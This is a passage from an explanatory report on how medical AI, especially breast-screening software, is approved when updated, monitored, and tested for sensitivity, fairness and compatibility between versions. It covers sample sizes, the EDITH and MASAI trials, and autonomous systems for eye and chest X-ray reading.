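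| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When proposed updates got steadily worse, comparing each one with the previous version let through about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by more than seven points. Comparing each one with the original prevented nearly all of that loss, but it worked badly when the quality of the proposals rose and fell, because once the AI had improved, a much worse version could still pass by being better than the original. Comparing each one with every approved version worked well in both cases.

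That rule also limited the number of mistaken approvals across the whole series of tests, which is necessary because a maker can keep submitting candidates. If each of 20 unacceptable candidates has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The stricter rule delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the period under the stricter rule and 77.1% when proposals were compared with the last version, though both ended at about 80%. A regulator might well accept that delay for a screening programme in which errors take years to appear.

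More seriously, the protection depends on conditions staying fairly stable. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the known guarantees held only if the data did not shift over time. In one of the 2019 simulations, the versions' relative performance kept changing. The strict rule approved bad updates that happened to test well, and sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original.

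Comparing a retrained version with the original can also set too low a standard if the original's performance has declined. If new X-ray machines reduce the original's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a retrained version with 79% sensitivity would pass a test that allows a two-point drop. A plan should therefore also set a minimum sensitivity and specificity.

### When the same patient gets a different answer

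Average performance can stay the same while many individual results change. Bilionis and colleagues studied this using records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted whether a person would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared several ways of retraining.

Retraining on all past data gave an average area under the curve of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 for retraining on only the latest period or not retraining at all. Between 0% and 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. Some of these changes may have corrected old errors, but a family could see a child's result change from high risk to low risk when nothing about the child had changed.

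Some of these changes are arbitrary because they depend on which cases happened to be in the training data. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly trained models on random resamples of the same records and checked how often the models gave a person the same answer. Retraining on all past data produced the most consistent answers. Even so, two models that performed almost equally well typically disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions. Disagreement is probably higher on this task than it would be in mammography, because a model with an area under the curve of 0.65 gives many patients borderline scores, and a good mammography AI should give fewer.

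The evidence on fairness in Bilionis and colleagues' paper is less clear than their summary, which says that retraining on only the latest period consistently widened gaps between groups. This method did give wider gaps than retraining on all past data when they compared groups by age, parents' education or income. But its gap in sensitivity between boys and girls was 13 percentage points, compared with 16 points when retraining on all past data and 21 points without retraining.

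Predictions were also less stable for some groups. They changed often for 5.4% of people from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households, and for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys. The study was so small that the difference between girls and boys amounts to only two or three children. These figures are a good reason to check each group after an update, but they are too uncertain to predict which group will do worse. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites earlier clinical research in which updating could narrow, widen or not affect gaps between groups. It compares the updated model with the original on the same labelled cases, so changes in the patients do not affect the comparison.

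An update that adds a new kind of data can disadvantage patients who don't have those data. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates using 78,475 emergency visits. If a hospital adds blood tests to a model, patients who weren't tested can lose places on the alert list to patients whose scores have risen, even though the model has no new information about the untested patients. The update that improved prediction moved patients without the new data down the list. Some of them may belong there, since doctors mostly order tests for patients who worry them. But doctors are also less likely to have tested patients whose illness they haven't suspected, and an alert could help those patients most.

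### Why doctors can do worse with a better AI

Doctors who use an AI for long enough learn where it tends to fail. Suppose that among 100 women with cancer, an AI misses 10, all of whom have very dense breasts. The doctors know this, read those scans with extra care and find 8 of the 10, so the screening programme misses 2 cancers. A new version of the AI misses 6, but these cancers are spread across all kinds of scans. The doctors still concentrate on dense breasts and find 1 of the 6. The AI's sensitivity has risen from 90% to 94%, while the programme's has fallen from 98% to 95%.

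Developers can measure how much of an old version's correct behaviour a new one preserves. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with 11 patients. The old model classifies 9 correctly and the new one 10, but the new model gets one of the original 9 wrong. Its compatibility is therefore 8/9, or 89%.

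That figure depends on the threshold, so they propose a measure based on ranking. It takes every pair of one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't:

compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly ÷ pairs that the old version ranks correctly

A better area under the curve (AUC) doesn't guarantee high compatibility. The lowest possible value is:

minimum compatibility = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC

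If an update raises the area under the curve from 0.80 to 0.82, compatibility could be as low as 0.62/0.80, or 78%. The new version could therefore be better on average but reverse more than a fifth of the pairs that the old version ranked correctly.

Ötles and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising a new model during training for reversing pairs the old model had ranked correctly. In a test on intensive-care records, this raised compatibility by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.5) without a significant loss in the area under the curve. The gain is small, and the measure only estimates how much an update might disrupt doctors' work. It also treats all the old version's correct rankings as equally important, although doctors may rely heavily on some and ignore others. Before the new version goes live, a programme could also show doctors real cases on which the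 two versions disagree.

### Checking the scans and the flags

A locked AI's results can still change if the scans it receives change. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, that the share of women an AI would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 women whose cancers were found at screening (91.4%) and 47 of 138 women with interval cancers (34.1%).

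If the AI had been live, the upgrade could have overwhelmed the arbitrators within days. A programme can guard against this by recording the machine model, software version and image settings for every scan, and retesting the AI before any of them changes. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences across the United Kingdom using images of a phantom, a test object that staff already scan for quality control. Because the phantom stays the same, any change in its image must come from the equipment or its settings.

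Different devices may also need different thresholds. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared a single threshold with device-specific ones on 22,673 mammograms from three devices in Switzerland. Their data included only 130 cancers, so the best threshold for each device is uncertain.

The share of women the AI flags is the easiest result to monitor, since it is available the same day. If a clinic screens 1,000 women a week and the AI usually flags 5%, the weekly number will average about 50 and vary by chance, nearly always between about 30 and 70. A control chart plots the weekly numbers against these limits and triggers an alarm when one falls outside them, so a tripling to 150 would be obvious in the first week.

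A smaller shift is harder to see. If the average rises to 60 a week, each week has only about an 8% chance of exceeding the upper limit. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such shifts sooner by adding up the excess:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's flags − expected flags − allowance)

If 50 flags a week are expected and the allowance is 5, a steady 60 adds 5 to the total each week. An alarm set at 30 goes off after about six weeks. A lower setting would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The mix of women also varies from week to week, which adds to the variation from chance and, as Kelly and colleagues found in London, makes gradual changes hard to detect.

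The AI could miss more cancers and flag more healthy women while its overall flag rate stays the same, so a stable rate doesn't prove that it still works. For the same reason, changing the threshold after an upgrade to restore the old rate doesn't show that the AI is flagging the right women.

### Waiting for outcomes

Only diagnoses can show whether the AI's sensitivity has changed, and in UK breast screening some are made three years later. Feng and colleagues (2022) suggest watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign. If a model predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could check how well it predicts 5-day survival. A breast screening programme could follow the share of screen-detected cancers that the AI flagged, which is known within weeks. An early outcome doesn't have to be a perfect substitute, because a false warning leads only to an investigation. But the share of cancers flagged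 would not reveal those that both the AI and the doctors had started to miss.

When doctors act on a prediction to prevent the outcome, good treatment can make the AI look less accurate. Feng and colleagues use the example of software that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would have an episode without treatment. If staff prevent 20 episodes, 40 warnings appear correct. If staff later respond faster and prevent 40, only 20 appear correct. The software hasn't changed, but its measured predictive value has fallen from 40% to 20%, and a control chart would raise an alarm. A hospital that retrained the model in response could start the feedback loop that makes later versions underestimate the danger.

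Before replacing a model, the hospital should therefore check whether treatment, patients or equipment have changed. Corbin and colleagues proposed withholding a random share of predictions, which would give the clearest answer where it is ethically acceptable. This difficulty mostly does not arise in breast screening.

It also matters who does the monitoring. A maker can combine data from many hospitals, which helps it detect rare failures, but it has a financial interest in finding that its product works. A hospital is more independent but has fewer cases. Feng and colleagues expect the two to share the work. They also want an independent body to monitor nationally, and a regulator able to suspend an AI whose performance falls at several sites. Sharing the work would have helped with the mammography upgrade, because the clinic knows when its equipment changes and the maker is more likely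 to know which changes affect the AI.

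## How many cases and how many years does trust take?

A hospital can measure an AI's false alarms within weeks, because nearly everyone it screens is healthy. If 10,000 healthy people produce 500 false alarms, the false positive rate is probably between 4.6% and 5.4%. Misses take much longer to measure. At 6 cancers per 1,000, a group of 10,000 includes only 60 people with cancer, and the estimate of sensitivity depends on those 60 alone.

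### An AI that has missed nothing yet

Suppose an AI finds the disease in all of the first 300 people who have it. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. But if the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or 4.9%. A clean record on 300 cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The general rule is:

chance of no misses among n cases = (1 − miss rate)ⁿ

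95% upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 6 cancers per 1,000, a programme has to screen about 50,000 people to see 300 cancers, and a few misses raise the number quickly:

| Misses seen | Cancers needed to show a miss rate below 1% | People screened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 79,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 105,000 |
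| 5 | 1,050 | 175,000 |

Even a very good AI will probably fail if the programme plans for only 300 cancers. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the programme needs about 1,900 cancers, or more than 300,000 people.

No breast AI comes close to missing only 1% of cancers once interval cancers count. A more practical aim is to measure sensitivity precisely:

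margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of cancers)

If an AI has a sensitivity of 80%, measuring that sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 250 cancers, or about 41,000 women screened. Measuring it to within two points takes about 1,540 cancers and 256,000 women, and measuring it to within one point takes over 6,000 cancers and a million women. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of cancers needed.

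### Every subgroup needs its own cancers

An AI can do well on average but badly for one group. To get the same assurance for a group that makes up 10% of the women screened, a programme needs 300 cancers from that group, which means screening 500,000 women in all. For a group that makes up 2%, it would need to screen 2.5 million women, more than the English programme screens in a year.

Tests for regulators are far smaller. The FDA (2024) cleared version 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial AI; MASAI had used an earlier version. The maker's main test set had 1,350 examinations with cancer, but its separate checks by ethnicity included only 37 cancers in Black women and 27 in Turkish women. Even if the AI had found all 27, its true miss rate could have been as high as 10.5%. At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error for 27 cancers would be 15 points either way. The maker's summary reports no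 deviations in any subgroup, but tests this small could have revealed only very large ones.

Checking many groups also produces false warnings. If a programme compares 20 groups with the average and uses the usual 5% cut-off for chance, about one group will look different even if the AI works equally well for all of them.

### The price of a firmer claim

MASAI showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading on interval cancers. Showing that it is better would take a far larger trial. The usual formula for comparing two rates is:

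women per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of meeting that standard if the difference is real.

Gommers and colleagues found 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with double reading and 1.55 with AI. If those were the true rates, the formula would give about 588,000 women per arm, or nearly 1.2 million in total, which is 11 times the size of MASAI.

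A rough check gives the same answer. Two arms of 588,000 people each would have about 1,035 and 911 interval cancers, a difference of 124. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 44, the square root of the total number of cancers. The expected difference is 2.8 times that, which is the multiple needed for 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level (1.96 plus 0.84).

A trial needs far fewer women if the AI's true effect is larger. Detecting a true reduction of 25% would take about 125,000 women per arm. MASAI, with 53,000 per arm, had at least an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if it was about 37% or more, so its failure to show one is weak evidence against a smaller reduction.

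### Cases for checking calibration

A common rule of thumb is to test a risk model on a sample that includes at least 100 people with the outcome. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 such people, ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to include more than 250 people with the outcome and as many without it.

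Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue against any fixed number, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. Their example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% do. They simulated repeated tests of a perfectly calibrated version and recorded how much the measured calibration curve varied by chance:

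| Patients who deteriorate | All patients | Typical spread of the measured curves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 233 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 200 | 466 | 15 to 20 points |
| 408 | 949 | 5 to 15 points |
| 918 | 2,137 | 5 to 10 points |

They considered 949 patients a sensible target, since more than doubling the number brought little improvement. Measuring the area under the curve well enough required only 347 patients, so a study can be large enough to test how a model ranks patients but too small to test its calibration.

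At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a programme would have to screen 68,000 women to reach 408 cancers. But each programme should do its own calculation, because Riley and colleagues found that more patients are needed when predicted risks fall in a narrower range.

The lowest scores are especially hard to check. Suppose an AI gives 6,000 women a risk of 0.1% each, and follow-up finds the 6 cancers expected. The true risk could still be from about 0.04% to 0.22%. Measuring it to within about 20% would take 100,000 women with that score, enough to expect 100 cancers.

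### EDITH: 660,000 women and three ways of reading

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is the UK trial planned after the AIMS research. Its planned enrolment is 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, according to its entry in ISRCTN, a public trial register (*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, 2025). Most will be aged 50 to 70, and women take part unless they opt out. The University of Warwick and Cambridge University Hospitals sponsor the trial.

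The researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days, so that everyone a centre screens on a given day is in the same arm. Each arm should have about 220,000 women:

| Arm | How the scan is read |
| --- | --- |
| Control | Two experts, without AI |
| AI as second reader | One expert, then the AI, which looks for cancers the expert may have missed |
| AI triage | The AI first; then one expert if it rates cancer unlikely, two if likely |

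In the triage arm, the experts can see the AI's result while they read. Human arbitrators review disagreements, as well as all scans in the triage arm with a very high AI score. Two experts read any scans that the AI cannot process, but the women still count in their assigned arm. Counting them this way may dilute the AI's measured effect, but it shows what a programme would get in practice.

The trial's two primary outcomes are cancers found at screening and recalls. The researchers will test whether each AI arm finds more cancers than the control arm, and they regard 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain. An AI arm passes on recalls if it adds no more than 2 per 1,000.

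The recall limit is strict. Every extra cancer found at screening needs a recall, so an arm that finds 1 more cancer per 1,000 can add only about 1 false alarm per 1,000. The Aberdeen safety net, used alone, added 5 recalls per 1,000 and would have exceeded this limit. Kelly and colleagues' margin on past scans was much looser and would have allowed about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

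The standard for cancer detection is less clear. If English screening finds 9 cancers per 1,000, a trial with arms of this size has about a 93% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 per 1,000, or somewhat less after allowing for the grouping by clinic day. But the null hypothesis in the register, which the data must rule out, covers any difference below 1 per 1,000. Taken literally, this would require a measured gain of about 1.6 per 1,000, more than MASAI's 1.4.

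EDITH's secondary outcomes include interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screen. The UK has more interval cancers to count than Sweden, about 3 per 1,000 women. By the formula above, EDITH has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 15% in interval cancers in either AI arm. That is much better than MASAI could do, but EDITH could still miss a true fall of 12%.

The researchers will also compare workload, costs, AI failures, the size and type of the cancers, and results by age, ethnicity, income and breast density. They plan to record how long readers spend on each case, which might show whether readers look less carefully at scans the AI has rated low risk.

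Each centre will use one randomly allocated AI product. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the researchers tested four systems for accuracy beforehand. If each of the four is used for an equal share of the women, the estimated gain in cancers found for each product will have a margin of error of about 1.1 per 1,000, as large as the gain the trial is designed to detect. The main trial can therefore show whether a way of using AI works, but it is unlikely to show whether a particular product does. The researchers plan to test the individual products near the end of the trial by running them on its mammograms.

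The trial started later than planned. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced it in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the planned start. The register later gave May 2026 as the start of enrolment and 30 November 2028 as the end. NHS England announced in November 2026 that recruitment had begun at Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* dates the announcement to 23 November.

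NHS England expects the women to take part over three years, so enrolment would end in late 2029. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says each centre begins with a short set-up period in which two experts read the scans as usual and may also consider the AI's result.

The primary analysis will come before anyone can count the interval cancers. The final analysis has to wait until all the women have had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. Even if enrolment ends on schedule, that will be the end of 2031 at the earliest, or late 2032 if follow-up takes the full three years.

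### The version on trial may be gone by then

MASAI's results on interval cancers came out in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial enrolled its first women. Version 2.1 of the AI had received US clearance 14 months earlier, in November 2024. A hospital that bought the newest version because of MASAI's main result was getting software that the trial had not tested.

More money or more sites would speed up the collection of cases but not the follow-up. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women screened, the whole English programme reaches 300 cancers in about six days, while a single service that screens 30,000 women a year needs just over a year. Both must then wait three years for the interval cancers to appear.

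A trial could use the same version of the software throughout, but by the end some women in it would be getting older software than women outside it. If the trial allowed updates, the result would apply to a mixture of versions, perhaps none of them still on sale.

### Counting the cancers found at screening

The quickest substitute for counting interval cancers is counting the cancers found at screening, which a programme knows within weeks. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. This was reassuring about safety, because an AI that missed many cancers would probably have lowered the detection rate.

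A higher detection rate is weaker evidence of benefit. In the full trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 people screened, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. The true ratio is very uncertain, but a programme can't assume that each extra cancer found at screening prevents an interval cancer.

An expert panel is more optimistic in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of MASAI's extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is the kind of cancer screening is supposed to find. The panel takes this to suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can have the same features, so they cannot rule out overdiagnosis.

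The detection rate can also hide missed cancers. If an AI found 20 more slow-growing cancers but missed 10 aggressive ones, the rate would still go up. Recording each cancer's size, grade and type would reveal part of the change, but the 10 missed cancers would not be in the screening records.

### Testing on stored scans

A developer can test a new version in days instead of years by running it on old scans whose outcomes are already known. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports, for example, that Kelly and colleagues' past scans came from women screened in 2015 and 2016. A stored collection can also include a much higher share of cancers than a clinic sees. In the test set for Transpara 2.1, 13% of the examinations had cancer. Finding 1,350 cancers through ordinary screening, at 6 per 1,000 women, would have required screening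 225,000 women.

This is the best way to find out quickly whether a new version reads scans worse than the old one. But the scans are old by the time the outcomes are known, and the thresholds that Kelly and colleagues set on old scans did not suit London's newer ones. A test of the AI alone would also have counted as successes all the early warnings that the AIMS arbitrators dismissed.

### Pooling programmes

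Several programmes can pool their results to reach the necessary number of cancers sooner. Pooling is especially useful for small subgroups, and may be the only way to study them. It shortens the time needed to enrol women but not the wait for outcomes.

The programmes also have to test roughly the same thing. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies with 447,676 examinations, which used different software versions and thresholds. One study counted a Transpara score of 8 or more as high risk, whereas MASAI gave a second reader only to scans that scored 10. A cancer that scored 9 would therefore count as correctly flagged in that study but get only one reader in MASAI. Follow-up also differs, with a Swedish programme counting interval cancers over about two years and a UK one over three.

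Programmes could avoid most of these problems by agreeing in advance on the version, the threshold and the length of follow-up. They would also have to report their results separately, so that the average does not hide a failure at one site.

### Does the evidence carry over to a new version?

Hospitals often have to rely on the manufacturer to say what a small update changed. The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used Transpara 1.7.3, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm as the version in MASAI. If so, MASAI's evidence about the software should still apply, but a hospital can't easily check that the algorithm is the same.

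Version 2.1 was a larger change. It has a redesigned algorithm and more varied training data, and it can compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations:

| Share given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
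| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Earlier false alarms by the doctors (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The new version was clearly better on the cancers that doctors had found, but no better on interval cancers, which were MASAI's primary outcome. It also gave more top scores to healthy women whom doctors had wrongly recalled. High scores may make doctors more inclined to recall such women again, but a study of stored scans can't show whether they would.

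The figures for interval cancers are nearly equal, but many of the cancers were scored differently. The new version raised 23 to the top score and lowered 24 from it, more than a quarter of those the old version had flagged. With so few cancers, the comparison also can't rule out a true loss or gain of about seven percentage points.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that AI may be near its limit, with at most 33.0% to 44.5% of interval cancers detectable on the earlier scan. Their data give some reason to doubt this, because 113 of the 200 cancers (56.5%) got the top score of 10 from at least one of the two versions of the AI. Some of those scores must be luck, since about one in ten of all examinations gets a 10. The researchers did not check whether the AI had marked the right place, so they can't separate lucky scores from real detections.

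MASAI's result therefore applies only partly to version 2.1. Doctors can reasonably expect the new version to find at least as many cancers at screening if they use it in the same way. Nobody has shown that it would lead to fewer interval cancers, and doctors in MASAI never used its new comparison with earlier scans. The version number may also not be enough to identify which evidence applies, because FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists another clearance for Transpara 2.1.0 in August 2026.

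EDITH could make later comparisons much stronger. At current UK rates, screening would find nearly 6,000 cancers among its 660,000 women, who would also have about 2,000 interval cancers. If two versions disagreed as often as they did in Norway, that many interval cancers would reduce the uncertainty from about seven percentage points to two. The researchers plan to share the images on request, so other teams could test new versions on fairly recent scans without waiting for a new trial.

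### Why the number of years depends on the disease

The time needed depends on how common the disease is, how soon a missed case is discovered and how small a miss rate the programme needs to show. The covid-19 model is relatively easy to test. Since 43% of the patients deteriorated, about 700 patients would include 300 cases, and doctors would know the outcomes by the end of the hospital stay. For a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, finding 300 cases would require screening 3 million people, however quickly each diagnosis could be confirmed.

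Slow diseases can make an AI look better than it is. If missed cases came to light at a steady rate, after two years on average, three years of follow-up would reveal about 78% of them. If the average were ten years, the same follow-up would reveal only 26%, and an AI that had missed 100 cases would appear to have missed 26. Longer follow-up would reveal more of the missed cases, but also more disease that began after the screening.

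Doctors can avoid most of this wait if they can confirm right away who has the disease, either by testing everyone or by testing a random sample of those the AI cleared. The time needed then depends mainly on how fast they can test enough people. In breast screening, doctors usually have to wait for the cancers to appear.

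## What has been asked of AI that works without a doctor's review?

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system whose results for diabetic eye disease take effect without a doctor reviewing the case. Eye disease was the first field in which the FDA allowed this autonomous use, probably in part because doctors can find out within days whether someone has diabetic eye disease, whereas a missed breast cancer may take years to appear.

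### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. Staff at an ordinary clinic can photograph a patient's retinas, and the IDx-DR software gives a positive or negative result. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result repeat the test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

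The FDA's decision rested partly on a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The sites' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and the developers locked the software before the trial began.

The reference standard was much stricter than one doctor's opinion. Certified photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice the area shown in the AI's images, and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin then graded the images. Participants were due to have these tests whatever the AI's result, so the trial largely avoided partial verification, the problem that makes sensitivity hard to measure in breast screening.

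The researchers had discussed the thresholds with the FDA in advance:

| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 80.7% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 89.8% |

The worst case assumes that the AI was wrong about all 40 people without a completed reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the AI exceeded both thresholds, and the measured figures did. But the confidence interval for sensitivity starts below 85%, so the true sensitivity may be lower than that.

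The AI missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so few of the misses were urgent. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of the disease identified using the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is loose, but they show that ophthalmologists also miss disease.

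An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in clinics to a stricter reference standard, which was based on better photographs, and to less selective recruitment of patients. A regulator who relied on the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3 of every 100 people with the disease, but in the trial it missed 13.

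The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* put the software at a "major level of concern", the highest of three levels. The FDA placed the device in class II, the middle risk category, with extra conditions known as special controls. The authorisation covered only retinopathy, in adults aged 22 or over who had not already been diagnosed with it. In the trial, 6 people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration got negative results. A patient who skips other eye examinations because of a negative result could therefore be harmed even if the result is correct about retinopathy.

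Repeating the screening every year limits the harm from a missed case. If the AI's misses were independent from year to year, fewer than 2% of people with the disease would get two false negatives in a row. The real share is probably higher, because an eye that the AI misread once may look similar a year later.

False alarms do less harm because a specialist examines the patient before any treatment. About 73% of positive results in the trial were correct, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA records. But the researchers had recruited extra people at high risk. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, only about half of the positive results would be correct.

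### What later use has shown

The clearest benefit of autonomous eye screening so far is that more people get tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the randomised ACCESS trial, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. The same paper reports that EyeArt, another system, had a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease that needed referral, across 30,405 screening episodes in England. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics have used the IDx-DR system.

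Neither result shows how many people lost sight after a false negative. This is hard to learn in ordinary use because nobody looks at the photographs of people whom the AI has cleared. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes this as a trade-off of autonomous reading, which improves speed and access but loses continual feedback from doctors.

Changes to the product have needed new evidence. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* tested a successor that uses a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. The study ran at eight clinics in 2023, and the FDA advised on its design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three more studies of a competing system, with over 1,200 patients in all.

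The maker paid for the first of these, and several employees of the company that makes the competing system co-wrote the second paper. Abràmoff founded IDx. An independent study that followed people after negative results would now add more than another company trial of accuracy.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

A chest X-ray can show many diseases, and an AI that reports one as normal has to rule out all of them. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first software that does this alone to receive a CE mark, which allows a product onto the EU market. It issues a report only when it finds no abnormality and leaves the other X-rays to radiologists.

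*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI reached a sensitivity above 99% at thresholds chosen for autonomous reporting. Specificity was only 28% to 67%, so the AI left many normal X-rays for radiologists to read.

Whether that is good enough depends on how many of the patients' X-rays are abnormal. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 X-rays from family doctors are abnormal. An AI with a sensitivity of 99% would wrongly report about 1 of these as normal and correctly clear between 246 and 590 of the 880 normal ones. In a hospital where 700 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, the same AI would miss 7 and clear only 84 to 201 of the 300 normal ones. Between 3% and 8% of its "normal" reports would be wrong, and it would save much less work.

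Doctors also disagree about what counts as normal. A harmless change in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might be alarming in a young one, and some researchers count every chronic change as abnormal while others don't. Even a correct report can mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal. An AI that reads only the image has no information about the weight loss.

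Several published tests were less demanding than the one IDx-DR faced. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested a product called qXR on 522 X-rays from an NHS trust. Five of the seven authors worked for qXR's maker. Only 64 of the X-rays were abnormal, so even if qXR had caught them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%.

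*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* tested software that its maker had not designed to identify normal X-rays. The researchers created a "normality" score by subtracting the highest abnormality score from 100. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* compared ChestEye, another Oxipit product, with a radiologist's report in Catalan primary care, so anything the AI found that the radiologist had missed would count as a false alarm.

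Once radiologists stop reading the normal X-rays, they can no longer find the AI's mistakes by chance. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. They don't expect voluntary reports of harm to be enough, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. They also worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal X-rays will become less sure of what a normal one looks like. Patients may also need persuading, since in a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous use.

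### Tuberculosis, where a laboratory checks the positives

In its 2021 guidelines on tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends software in place of a human reader for chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. A positive result leads to a laboratory test for the bacteria, usually on a sputum sample, so the software doesn't settle the diagnosis.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 20 have tuberculosis, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It flags 18 of the 20, along with 294 people without the disease. The laboratory then runs 312 tests instead of 1,000 and rules out tuberculosis in nearly all of the 294. The 2 people with tuberculosis whom the software missed go home untested.

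A false positive rate of 30% is acceptable here because the follow-up sputum test is safe and fairly quick. It would be too high in breast screening, where a recall means a clinic visit and perhaps a biopsy. The two missed cases are more serious, because untreated tuberculosis can kill and spread. But if a district has no radiologist and can't afford 1,000 laboratory tests, the realistic alternative may be to test only people with obvious symptoms, which could miss more cases.

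### Utah's prescription pilot

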